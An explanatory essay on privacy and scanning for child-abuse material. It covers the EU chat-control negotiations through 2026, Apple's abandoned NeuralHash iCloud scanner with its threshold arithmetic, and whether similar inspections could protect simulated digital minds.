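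The American legal scholar Lessig (2006), in *Code v2*, considered an almost perfect search long before Apple's proposal. He imagined the FBI releasing a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Without the owner ever noticing, the worm scans each hard disk for one classified document that is illegal to possess. It sends an alert to the FBI if it finds the document and erases itself if it doesn't.

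Whether the worm wrongs an innocent owner depends on why privacy matters. If privacy is meant to spare people disruption, the worm does no harm, but if it is meant to respect their dignity, a search without good reason is an insult even when nobody notices it. Lessig also describes the legal scholar William Stuntz's view that privacy limits which laws a state can enforce. For example, a ban on bedroom searches discourages laws against contraceptives, because police would struggle to find evidence. On this view, a perfect scanner is dangerous because it makes bad laws practical to enforce.

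Some civil libertarians welcome searches that reveal only crimes. In Reason's *The Pinpoint Search*, Julian Sanchez quotes the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, who argues that America's founders feared searches that exposed private diaries, and that these searches avoid this. But Sanchez worries that police would use accurate searches to harass unpopular people. Scanning everyone would stop police from choosing whom to search, but it would subject everyone to a search without suspicion.

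Lessig would accept digital surveillance under strict conditions. Someone would have to certify that the program does only what its stated purpose requires, a judge would have to review the result before anyone acted on it, and, with rare exceptions, prosecutors could not use what it found to pursue other crimes. These conditions would largely address the worry about state power for as long as legislators kept them in force, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a search without suspicion is insulting in itself.

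### An inspector that forgets

The automated inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagine would spare people some of the harm that phone scanners do, because no moderator would look at a family's private pictures and no company would store them. Richard Posner, an American judge whom Lessig quotes, went further and argued that machine processing cannot as such invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. That defence may not work here, since the proposed inspector is a digital mind. If it is sentient, someone does look through the owner's files, and erasing the inspector's memory afterwards would not change that.

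The inspector also needs more access than a photo scanner does, because a suffering mind could be in any program on the computer. Abelson and colleagues want every security program to have only the powers its job requires, but the inspector's job seems to require full access to the computer. An attacker who took over the inspector would control the whole computer.

Reporting only a verdict limits how much one inspection can reveal. It protects the owner less if the authorities can return with a different question, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one possibility among a million. The owner would need to know that the question stays the same.

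The inspector could be easier to check than a scanner for abuse images in one respect: its makers could publish its rules in full, because the rules need not refer to a secret collection of illegal pictures. But auditors would also want to test it on real examples, as Abelson and colleagues demand for phone scanners, and testing it on a mind that was really suffering would mean causing the suffering it is meant to prevent.

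Stuntz's argument applies especially to private computers. A law against tormenting digital minds might be impossible to enforce without inspections, but a government with the power to inspect could also enforce bans on books or violent games. Lessig's conditions would help, but someone would still have to decide what inspectors may look for.

Even if the inspector forgot what it saw, it would still be searching people without suspicion. Requiring a warrant would address this, but if the authorities wanted to send the inspector in remotely, every computer would have to be built to admit it. Abelson and colleagues object to dormant scanners on everyone's devices because attackers could exploit them without a warrant. Officials could avoid this risk by bringing the inspector to a particular suspect's computer, but they would then miss any victim whose existence nobody outside the simulation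 had suspected.

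## The middle positions, and the EU regulation from 2022 to 2026

Two compromises lie between making companies scan everyone and forbidding them to scan anyone. Voluntary scanning lets a company choose to check its users' messages. A targeted order makes a company search particular people's accounts after a judge agrees there is good reason. The European Union (EU) has been negotiating a law on the subject since 2022, and by 2026 the argument was mostly between national governments, which wanted voluntary scanning, and the European Parliament, which wanted targeted orders.

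The European Commission drafts EU laws of this kind. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then have to agree on a single text. They usually do this in trilogues, closed meetings where their negotiators bargain with the Commission present. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and that country negotiates on the Council's behalf.

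### Why companies need permission to scan

In the EU, a company needs a special law to check its own messaging service for abuse material, because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications and makes no exception for such checks. The directive did not cover messaging apps or webmail until December 2020, when a new telecoms law brought them under it, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note the presidency wrote for the other governments in June. After that change, companies that had scanned for years needed an exemption. Lawmakers passed a temporary one that took effect in August 2021, and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

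The exemption does not require anyone to scan. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, names five companies that do so voluntarily: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. Their users can avoid scanning only by switching to other services.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed a permanent law on 11 May 2022. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, describes it as a response to the rapid growth of abuse material online and to the failings of a system in which companies scanned only if they wished. At its core was the detection order, which would come about in four steps:

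1. A messaging or storage company assesses the risk that offenders will use its service, and tries to reduce it.
2. If a significant risk remains, a national authority asks a court or an independent administrative body for an order.
3. The order makes the company look for known material, new material or grooming, for up to two years (one year for grooming).
4. The company reports what it finds to a new EU Centre, which also supplies the fingerprints to search for, and the Centre passes credible reports to the police.

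So a judge might have approved the search under the Commission's plan too, but the order would have named a service rather than a suspect, and the company would generally have had to scan every user's content.

The proposal left the choice of technique to the company, but an encrypted service that received an order would have had to scan on its users' devices or give up the encryption.

### How Parliament and the governments answered

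Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. It kept compulsory orders but limited them to specific people. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* explains that each order would need approval from a judicial authority, apply for a limited time, and be a last resort. Parliament also ruled out scanning end-to-end encrypted messages.

The governments needed two more years to agree. Denmark, which held the presidency in the second half of 2025, tried to revive compulsory orders that would reach encrypted services, but gave up in the autumn after several governments, including Germany's, objected. Table.Media's *Chat control* (2025) reported in mid-November that Germany would accept a text without the compulsory orders. On 26 November the Council agreed on such a text, which would make the temporary exemption permanent so that companies could keep scanning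 voluntarily. Companies would have to assess their risks and remove illegal content on request, and the riskiest services might have to help develop protective technology.

Some critics doubted that scanning would stay voluntary. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a collection of press reports and comment, quotes the writer Ken Macon, who argued that the text rewards services that scan and penalises those that don't. A company that wanted to avoid a high-risk label would have had a reason to scan. But by June 2026 the presidency was considering dropping the risk categories, which would remove much of that incentive.

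| | Can authorities make a company scan private messages? | Whose messages? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Yes | Generally everyone on the service | Included |
| Parliament, 2023 | Yes, with a judge's approval | Specific people under suspicion | Excluded |
| Council, 2025 | No, the company decides | Everyone on the service | No duty to scan them |

Parliament's position is therefore stricter on companies than the governments' and more protective of users. It would force an unwilling company to search a suspect's account, but would stop a willing company from searching everybody else's. The governments would leave both choices to the company, which is why compromise has proved so hard.

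### Why compulsory scanning lost

Compulsory scanning lost support for several reasons that reinforced each other, although nobody in these negotiations denied that child abuse is serious or that offenders use messaging services.

The orders covered too many innocent people. Pingen reports that campaigners, academics and several governments feared blanket surveillance of communications, and in 2023 the Council's own lawyers judged that searching people's messages without suspicion would be unlawful. A government that wanted to act against abuse could reasonably hesitate to work for years on a law that courts might strike down.

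Including encrypted services also let opponents argue from safety as well as privacy. Parents who worry about strangers contacting their children may also worry about their phones being hacked. In February 2026 Germany's data protection authorities warned that breaking encryption would endanger everyone's communications and give criminals a weakness to exploit, according to MLex's *Drop chat control from European CSAM rules, German data watchdogs urge* (2026). They supported strong action against abuse in the same statement.

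Governments could also vote against compulsory scanning and still expect most of the existing reports to continue, because the biggest companies were already scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily. Rejecting the orders would have been much harder if it had meant ending all scanning.

The Council's voting rules favour opponents. Four or more countries with over 35% of the EU's population can block a law of this kind, so compulsory scanning could fail even while most governments were willing to accept it. Germany alone has nearly a fifth of the population.

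The Commission and Parliament both still wanted some kind of compulsory order in 2026, and the disagreement moved to how narrowly to target it.

### The exemption lapses and returns

The permanent law clearly would not be ready by April 2026, so in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the temporary exemption by two years. The Council accepted this unchanged. On 11 March, Parliament backed an extension by 458 votes to 103, with 63 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. But it did so only with limits that the presidency thought greatly narrowed the exemption. Two rounds of talks failed within a week.

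Parliament voted again on 26 March. According to Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning and whom Tsai quotes, members first voted by a majority of one against the automated assessment of unknown photos and chat texts. They then rejected what remained of the proposal by 311 votes to 228. An extension with limits had received 458 votes two weeks earlier, so at least 230 of its supporters did not vote for the final version. Some may have found it too weak and others too strong, but their reasons can't be determined from the totals alone.

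The exemption lapsed on 3 April. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, had expressed grave concern on the day of the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. ACT, a technology trade association, complained in *Policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026) that companies had lost the legal clarity that let them detect and remove abuse material. Some large companies kept scanning anyway, which Meister calls illegal in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026).

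In June Roberta Metsola, the president of the Parliament, encouraged governments to revive the exemption that Parliament had rejected. The Council presidency noted that this would be unprecedented in these circumstances. It also warned that this could put the permanent law at risk, because the Council wanted to make the exemption permanent, while Parliament would accept it only as a stopgap, if at all.

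The governments went ahead on 2 July, so a different voting rule applied. At second reading, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 votes, to reject or amend a Council position. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the exemption, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained. The rejection failed because absences and abstentions had the same effect as votes for the exemption. An amendment to limit scanning to suspects whom judges had identified also fell short of 361, with 322 votes for and 255 against.

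One important amendment did pass, excluding end-to-end encrypted communications. Breyer dismissed it as symbolic, since companies don't scan encrypted messages anyway. But France, in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Entwurf einer Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), expressed deep concern about the amendment's very broad wording and objected to pre-empting a group of encryption experts due to report in November. This suggests that at least one large government hoped to keep scanning of encrypted services possible.

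The Council approved the amended text on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. The result is Regulation 2026/1881, which is valid until 3 April 2028. Companies may again look for known material, new material and grooming in unencrypted messages. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes several safeguards:

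- Companies should use the least intrusive technology available.
- Text scanners should look only for patterns that suggest abuse, and should not be able to work out what a conversation is about.
- Grooming detectors should rely on objective signs of risk, such as a large age difference and the likely presence of a child.
- Companies should delete data they no longer need, and in any case within 12 months of detecting suspected abuse.
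- They should publish yearly figures on cases found, complaints and false positives.

The preamble also states that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, not only those it flags. Lawmakers still allowed it for a limited time because they judged that it helps to identify and rescue victims.

### Six trilogues without a deal

Meanwhile, negotiators on the permanent law had provisionally agreed by summer on how companies should report abuse and on most of the EU Centre's work. Tar (2026), in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*, reported after the trilogue of 29 June that detection, which covers scanning, was the main unresolved issue.

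Encryption also seemed settled, though accounts of the agreement differ. Meister reported on 12 June that the institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, which would probably rule out client-side scanning as well. Ten days later the presidency said that encrypted communications would be within the law's scope, but that the law would not weaken security measures or oblige companies to decrypt messages or create access to them. A company might still want to scan encrypted content voluntarily. The presidency's version would leave it that choice, while an outright exclusion would deny it the exemption.

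For unencrypted private messages, the presidency suggested combining the compromises. Companies could search on their own initiative if they notified the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend the searches. Authorities could also order searches of specific users' messages. The presidency avoided calling these users "suspects" to keep the law from interfering with criminal procedure. Parliament remained very critical of companies searching on their own initiative, even for known material.

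Many governments in turn disliked targeted orders. According to Meister, they had considerable doubts that such orders would be useful, because investigators who already have a suspect can demand the suspect's data from the company and examine it themselves. This is a good objection. A targeted order would mainly help when police need the company to keep watching a suspect's account, or when they suspect a group whose members they can't yet name. It can't uncover a case that nobody has noticed.

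At the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, Ireland (which had taken over the presidency in July) introduced "search plans", in which a company would apparently set out which technology it meant to use and how it would prevent errors. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, found from an internal document that even Germany's negotiators were not sure exactly what the term meant. The searches would cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. Searching part of a service could still include a great many innocent people. The governments insisted that scanning must detect at least as many cases as voluntary scanning already did, and feared that searching only individuals would detect fewer.

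The meeting produced a deal on the EU Centre's tasks but none on private messages. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026) credited public pressure and Parliament's firmness. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *Chat Control 2*, a post on a Swedish campaign site, that the presidency later conceded it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning, so an order narrow enough for the second group was too narrow for the first.

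### The German cable and the December talks

The sides were still far apart, according to a cable that Germany's mission in Brussels sent home on 18 November and journalists later published. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known material, new material and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known material. Parliament's negotiators also wanted to limit searches to known material, and insisted that searches target specific users and be approved in advance.

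Governments gave several reasons for a broad law. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some companies from scanning widely across the EU. France argued that the governments had already made a concession by leaving out encrypted messages, and France and Hungary refused to leave out grooming as well.

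The Spanish example shows that abuse material is easy to find on a major platform, but it is less helpful in the dispute over private messages. Finding a video that anyone can watch doesn't require opening private messages, and the negotiators had far less trouble agreeing on searches of public content. The Commission's argument that a temporary exemption gives a company little reason to invest in scanning bears more directly on private messages.

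Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, gave a legal reason for refusing. She told Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and that courts would strike it down. If she is right, child-protection groups might win a broad law and then lose it at the first judgment.

Parliament's lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, had reached compromises with the presidency that the negotiators for the other political groups would not support. According to the cable, the presidency also considered bypassing those negotiators by bringing in the leaders of their groups. The presidency has denied contacting the leaders.

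At the start of December, journalists published another leaked document. Reuter reports that, according to the German Bar Association, Ireland had proposed dropping the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Such a text would not require companies to scan their users' phones, but it might make it legal for them to do so. *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor* (Fazi, 2026), a hostile commentary, describes a leaked draft that would let an independent administrative authority order scans of all users' private messages when offenders had used part of a service. If this description is accurate, the negotiators had moved much of the way back to the Commission's 2022 proposal.

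The leaks suggested that governments might ask for both voluntary scanning and broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, called this ridiculous. He argued that when the choice is between mass surveillance and targeted measures, having both is not a compromise. To the governments it looked like one, because they would be accepting compulsory orders that they had rejected a year before.

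National ambassadors discussed the matter on 2 December. Reuter wrote that afternoon that the talks were far from certain to finish on schedule. As of 7 December, the next trilogue was due the following day. Ireland had a reason to hurry because, according to a Brussels source cited in *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026), Lithuania takes over the presidency in January and did not intend to put any effort into the law. The same source said governments were discussing whether to abandon the larger law if they could make voluntary scanning permanent. Without a deal, the temporary exemption continues until April 2028, so governments that like voluntary scanning can wait.

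### Campaigners and public opinion

Child-protection groups have campaigned hard for voluntary detection as well as compulsory duties. In December 2025 ECLAG, a coalition of child-rights advocates, asked for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. That request is close to the Council's position, though ECLAG also wanted compulsory duties.

Their opponents include digital-rights groups, many security researchers and the German Bar Association, whose president, Stefan von Raumer, said that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because it is voluntary for companies. He also wanted lawyers' conversations with their clients to be protected. The website Fight Chat Control helps people contact their representatives. In December, the alliance Chatkontrolle stoppen ("Stop Chat Control") wrote to Germany's justice minister,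 reminding her that a year earlier the government had ruled out scanning without suspicion, and complaining that the interior ministry was now supporting it in Brussels.

Both sides can point to popular support. Supporters of detection laws have the 2023 petition, and Fazi reports that hundreds of thousands of people have signed petitions against such laws. Petitions show that many people care, but the people who sign them are not a representative sample of the public.

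A survey is more informative if it asks about the choice lawmakers face. The 2021 ECPAT survey asked people to weigh detecting abuse against their own privacy. The EU's negotiators accept both values but disagree about whether to search everyone or only suspects, and whether a company or a judge should decide. The broad sympathy for detection that the survey found is therefore compatible with the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council.

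A survey would have to describe the search to find out which option people prefer. "Detecting child abuse" and "scanning everyone's private messages" can refer to the same program, and people would probably respond to the two phrases quite differently. The survey could ask whether a company may check every unencrypted message for known abuse images, then ask the same about software that classifies new photos or interprets conversations. It could also ask whether a judge should first have to name a suspect.

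### Voluntary inspection of simulations

Voluntary scanning of private simulations would rely on companies that rent out computers. Such a company could state in its contracts that it may examine customers' programs for signs of suffering, and could stop a program or alert the authorities if it found any. The EU's safeguards would carry over fairly well. The company could be required to use the least intrusive method, delete what it didn't need and publish its error rates, although nobody could calculate those rates without an agreed way to tell which programs suffer.

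Companies would have less reason to search for suffering programs than for abuse material. Customers find abuse images revolting, but many think suffering programs are impossible, and a company that searched for them might lose business to a competitor that didn't. Some companies might still search because their staff took the possibility seriously or because they wanted a reputation for decency.

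Supporters of inspecting private simulations would also have no existing practice to defend. Large companies scanned messages before the ePrivacy Directive applied to them, so when Parliament let the exemption lapse, supporters of scanning could warn of losing it. Nobody routinely inspects rented computers for suffering minds, and that would remain true if a legislature did nothing.

Voluntary inspection also works badly for a computer at home. No company stands between the owner and the program the way a messaging company stands between two users. The owner could invite an inspector in, but the people most likely to do so have nothing to hide. The makers of the chip or the operating system could build in a check instead, but that would be a form of device scanning and would face the objections already raised against scanning phones.

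### Targeted inspection of simulations

Parliament's model would let a judge approve the inspection of a particular person's computer. A former colleague might testify that the owner was running a mind that begged for its life, or the owner might boast about it in writing. The judge would weigh this evidence and limit what the inspector could examine and for how long.

The requirement of suspicion transfers easily to simulations, but Parliament's limit to known material does not. Nobody has a confirmed example of a suffering program, so that limit would permit no inspections if applied literally. Legislators would have to let inspectors judge new cases, which Parliament has resisted for private messages. Legislators might accept such judgments more readily for a single suspect than for millions of users, because a mistake would expose only one person's files.

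The governments' doubt about targeted orders also applies to inspecting simulations. If the police have enough evidence to persuade a judge, they may be able to seize the computer under an ordinary warrant. A special system of inspection would then add little, provided that tormenting a digital mind was already a crime. The police would need expert help to work out what they had seized, and a way to avoid harming the victim, because switching off the computer to preserve the evidence might kill the digital mind.

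A compromise like the search plans could allow inspections of more than a single suspect but not of everyone. An authority might inspect only rented machines above a certain size, or only programs designed to imitate a whole brain. It would catch some cases without a tip-off, but it would also search innocent researchers. The political argument would then be about how large a group an authority may search because a few of its members could be doing harm.

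### A victim without a constituency

Abused children can't vote, but they have powerful advocates, including charities, police forces and ministers. Some survivors describe their abuse as adults, and parents can imagine the same thing happening to their own child. In 2026 the president of the European Parliament helped revive a measure that Parliament had voted down. Even with this support, compulsory scanning failed and voluntary scanning lapsed for more than three months.

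Simulated beings would have nothing comparable. A being that someone creates and deletes on a private computer cannot write to a legislator afterwards. It has no parents to write for it, and no voter has ever been in its position. But the people whom inspections would inconvenience already exist and can organise. They include everyone with a computer, companies that sell computing power, and customers with trade secrets to protect.

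Other people could speak for such beings, as campaigners do for farm animals, which have gained some legal protection even though they can't vote. Some digital minds might also speak for themselves. But while most people who watch a film of a pig in pain will believe it is suffering, many who heard a recording of a program pleading for help would wonder whether the program was conscious.

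## Whether a scanner can reveal only forbidden material: Apple's 2021 system

Client-side scanning and the automated inspector both depend on a search that reveals only forbidden material. Apple came closest to building one with the iCloud photo scanner it announced in August 2021. Apple wanted to learn nothing about a customer's photos unless the account held a collection of listed abuse images.

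Apple never deployed the system, but it published the design in enough detail to show which parts of its promise depended on mathematics and which on trust.

### How the phone checks a photo

The check starts with NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that Apple developed. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), a neural network trained by Apple on pairs of images turns each picture into a long series of numbers. The software then reduces the series to a fingerprint, a short string of ones and zeros.

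Apple's NeuralHash can only detect whether two images are versions of the same picture. *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photo and its black-and-white version, which share one fingerprint. NeuralHash cannot recognise abuse, because Apple didn't train it on abuse images.

The phone's operating system also includes the list of abuse fingerprints. Apple first "blinds" the list by scrambling every entry with a secret that stays on its servers. Someone who took the phone apart would find only numbers that reveal nothing about the images. This addresses Levy and Robinson's concern that outsiders might extract a list kept on the phone.

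Apple's system compares the fingerprints of a customer's photos with a list that the phone can't read. It uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the items that two collections share without revealing the rest of either. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's variant reveals the overlap only if it is larger than a fixed number.

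For each photo, the phone makes a "safety voucher", a small package that it uploads to iCloud with the photo. The voucher contains the photo's fingerprint and a reduced copy of the picture, inside two layers of encryption.

The phone makes the key to the outer layer by combining the photo's fingerprint with an entry from the blinded list. Apple's servers can work out the same key only if the two match, so they can't open the voucher for a picture of a dog. The phone can't tell which vouchers will open, because it doesn't have the secret used to blind the list.

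The inner layer cannot be opened until the account has enough matches. Apple achieves this with threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a certain number of them can rebuild it but any smaller number reveals nothing about it. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the left edge of a graph. One point on the line doesn't reveal the key, because lines through that point cross the edge at every height, but a second point determines the line and therefore the key. The same method works with a curve that takes 30 points to determine, with each matching photo supplying one point.

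Apple could still have counted how many outer layers opened, and a company record that a customer had two or three apparent matches would be damaging. The phone therefore replaces some real vouchers with synthetic ones that contain only noise. Apple cannot distinguish these from true matches until an account passes the threshold.

### What Apple sees after 30 matches

Apple set the initial threshold at 30 matching photos. Once an account passed it, Apple could open the vouchers for those photos and no others. A server would check the reduced copies with a different perceptual hash, in case someone had doctored innocent pictures to fool NeuralHash. An Apple employee would then look at the copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, and the customer could appeal.

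The threshold protects innocent people but leaves some children less protected. Apple's system would have missed a customer with a dozen listed images, as well as one with a thousand new images not yet on the list.

Apple called its system much more private than scanning in the cloud. The search itself would have revealed much less to the company, since a conventional server-side scanner has access to every photo and Apple's would have opened almost none. But Apple already held the keys to ordinary iCloud photos in 2021 and could have opened them if it chose or if a court ordered it to. The vouchers limited only what the scanner revealed. Critics also cared about where the search took place, and Apple's system was more intrusive than its competitors' in that respect because part of it ran on the customer's own phone.

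### The arithmetic of the threshold

In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) reports testing NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse material. Three falsely matched the list. To be cautious, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million in real use, about 33 times the rate in the test.

At an error rate of one in a million, a customer with 100,000 innocent photos would have an expected 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1 false matches. Roughly one such customer in ten would have a false match, so a system that reported people for a single match would have been unusable without further checks.

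Now suppose that the errors are independent, meaning that a false match on one photo makes a false match on another no more likely. The chance of at least 30 false matches is then very close to

e^(−0.1) × 0.1³⁰ ÷ 30!

The first term is about 0.9. The second is 1 divided by 10³⁰. The last, 30! (30 × 29 × 28 and so on down to 1), is about 2.7 × 10³². The result is about 3 in 10⁶³.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion, and *Expanded Protections for Children* gives this as a yearly figure. With a billion accounts, that would mean fewer than one wrongly flagged account every thousand years on average.

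Most of the gap between the two numbers probably comes from the library size Apple assumed. It treated every customer as having more photos than its largest real library. At one error in a million and a threshold of 30, the chance of a wrongful flag reaches one in a trillion only when a library has almost six million photos. For a library of 100,000 photos, a threshold of eight would have been enough to keep the chance below one in a trillion.

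All of this depends on the errors being independent, which there are good reasons to doubt. People take many pictures of the same child, the same street or the same kind of document. If NeuralHash makes an error on one picture, it may well make errors on similar ones. Sarah Jamie Lewis of Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike.

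Apple ran a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as six in a million, which is above Apple's supposed worst case.

The table shows how much each assumption matters for a library of 100,000 photos. The cases are invented, but the calculations follow from them.

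| Assumption about the errors | Chance of at least 30 false matches |
|---|---|
| One in a million, independent | About 3 in 10⁶³ |
| Six in a million, independent | About 5 in 10⁴⁰ |
| One in 10,000, because this owner takes a kind of photo that NeuralHash handles badly | About 1 in 4 million |
| One in a million, but the library includes 30 similar photos that all match if one does, and each counts | About 1 in a million |

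Raising the error rate sixfold hardly matters, because a probability of 5 in 10⁴⁰ is still negligible. In the last two cases, the probability is far above Apple's limit of one in a trillion. So the published test, which counted errors photo by photo, was the wrong way to check that limit. A better test would have been to run NeuralHash on many real photo libraries and see whether the false matches clustered in a few of them.

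A second hash and a human reviewer would have checked the matches before anyone reported a wrongly flagged customer to the police. The likely harm was that a stranger at Apple would look at small copies of 30 or more private photos. That is a real breach of privacy, but a much smaller harm than a false accusation.

### Who decides what is on the list

The cryptography ensures that Apple can open only photos that match the list, but not that the list contains only abuse images. Apple couldn't check the list's contents because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may lawfully possess the material. Apple therefore planned for the possibility that someone had added other pictures, by mistake or under pressure.

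Apple's main defence was a rule that every fingerprint had to be on the lists of at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. If American officials forced NCMEC to add a photo of a protest, its fingerprint wouldn't reach anyone's phone unless a foreign organisation had listed the same photo.

Apple's reviewers would still have had to check a photo that was on both lists. If it showed a protest instead of abuse, they would have passed the case to Apple's engineers without reporting the customer. A government that wanted to find protesters this way would also have had to tell the reviewers what to look for and force them to report it. Apple promised to refuse any such request.

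The list would have been identical on every phone worldwide, and Apple planned to publish a cryptographic summary that customers could compare with the one on their own device. This was meant to stop Apple from secretly giving a suspect a different list. Outside auditors could also have confirmed that every entry came from the participating organisations, without seeing any of the images.

These defences work well against one corrupt organisation or one government acting in secret, but less well against the cooperating governments that worried Abelson and colleagues. Most critics accepted the cryptographic proofs and focused on the people and institutions around them. The system could have kept photos private if they weren't on the list, but the list would have been limited to forbidden material only as long as those people and institutions behaved well.

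### From announcement to withdrawal

Apple announced the photo scanner on the same day as Communication Safety, a feature that warns children about nude pictures. Many people confused the two, and some thought Apple would search everyone's messages. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, acknowledged the confusion a week later, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). By then Apple's critics included security researchers, EFF, Edward Snowden (who had exposed American mass surveillance in 2013), Facebook's former security chief and some of its own employees.

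Apple tried to persuade its critics with technical detail. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that the document, released on 13 August, gave the threshold of 30 matching images and described the protections against government misuse. Later that month, researchers reported that unrelated pictures could have the same NeuralHash fingerprint. Apple had designed the second hash and the human review partly for such collisions, but the reports made its error figures harder to defend.

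Opponents of device scanning thought Apple's design was too intrusive, but some child-safety advocates were lukewarm because they thought it was too cautious. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Apple’s Curate’s Egg* (2021), SafeToNet Foundation complained that this was "above all a PRIVACY announcement, not a safeguarding announcement". The foundation thought Apple was approaching child safety from an absolutist view of privacy.

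In September 2021 Apple postponed the scanner to "collect input and make improvements". In December 2022 it abandoned the plan. That month it also introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that applies end-to-end encryption to iCloud photos. (Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in 2025 after a secret legal demand, and Martin (2026), in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, reported in August that it had apparently gone back to court over the issue.)

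Apple explained its decision more fully in August 2023, after Heat Initiative, an American campaign group, pressed it to search iCloud. In a reply that Wired published, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new weaknesses for thieves to exploit. He also feared that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages for other things.

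Critics had made the same objections in 2021, when Apple thought it could answer them. Apple's later argument against relying on the safeguards is significant because Apple had designed them. But in the letter Apple didn't identify a fault in the matching protocol, and it also had a reputation for privacy to protect. Apple never ran the system on real customers, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence about whether engineers can build such a system than about whether a company can defend one in public.

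### The warning system Apple kept

Communication Safety takes a different approach to privacy by sending nothing to Apple or the police. A classifier on a child's device checks for nudity in pictures that the child receives or is about to send. If it detects any, the device blurs the picture and shows the child a warning, options for getting help and a choice of whether to continue.

As first announced, the feature could also alert the parents of a child under 13, but only if the parents had asked for alerts and the child chose to continue after being told about the alert. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* raised the common worry that such alerts could out gay and transgender children. Apple removed the automatic alerts before releasing the feature in December 2021. It later extended the warnings to videos and turned them on by default for younger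 children.

Communication Safety uses a classifier, so it can respond to a picture that isn't on any list, which NeuralHash can't do. A higher error rate is also acceptable. If it wrongly blurs a photo of a beach, the child can tap through the warning to see the photo. Apple didn't need a threshold of 30 or a team of reviewers, because no stranger sees the picture and no one gets reported.

The drawback is that the feature can't help a child who ignores the warning or is too frightened to refuse, and it does nothing about adults who collect abuse images. It is similar to the on-phone warnings that Levy and Robinson proposed for grooming.

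Apple has kept to this division. In July, Nicolas (2026) noted in *CSAM-Streit* that Apple warns people about nude pictures but doesn't check what they store in iCloud.

### The lawsuits over the withdrawal

Survivors of recorded abuse sued Apple in 2024. Two of them, who use the names Amy and Jessica, said pictures of their abuse were still circulating through iCloud. They argued that iCloud was a defective product because it did not detect known abuse images, which Apple could have done with PhotoDNA, as its competitors did, or with its own NeuralHash.

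Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court in San Jose, dismissed the case on 13 July 2026. The plaintiffs can't file it again, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), though their lawyer said they were considering their options. Wise based the decision on Section 230, the American law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

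The plaintiffs tried to avoid Section 230 by challenging the design of iCloud instead of its contents. Goldman's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* explains that this failed because a tool that detects abuse images has to review what users have stored. The judge therefore treated Apple's choice not to use one as a decision about moderating content, which the law protects. She distinguished this from an earlier case about Twitter's faulty system for reporting abuse, which the company could have repaired without monitoring posts. Apple also had not broken its duty to report abuse material to NCMEC, because it had never identified the material.

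Judge Wise was unhappy with the result. She wrote that the law neither forbids nor requires companies to search for abuse images, and that lawmakers would have to require such searches if they wanted them done. She accepted that millions of people would then lose some privacy. Goldman, a law professor, thinks she underestimated that loss, and points out that her opinion mentions encryption only twice. He expects the case to go to the federal appeals court for the western states, where he thinks the outcome is unpredictable.

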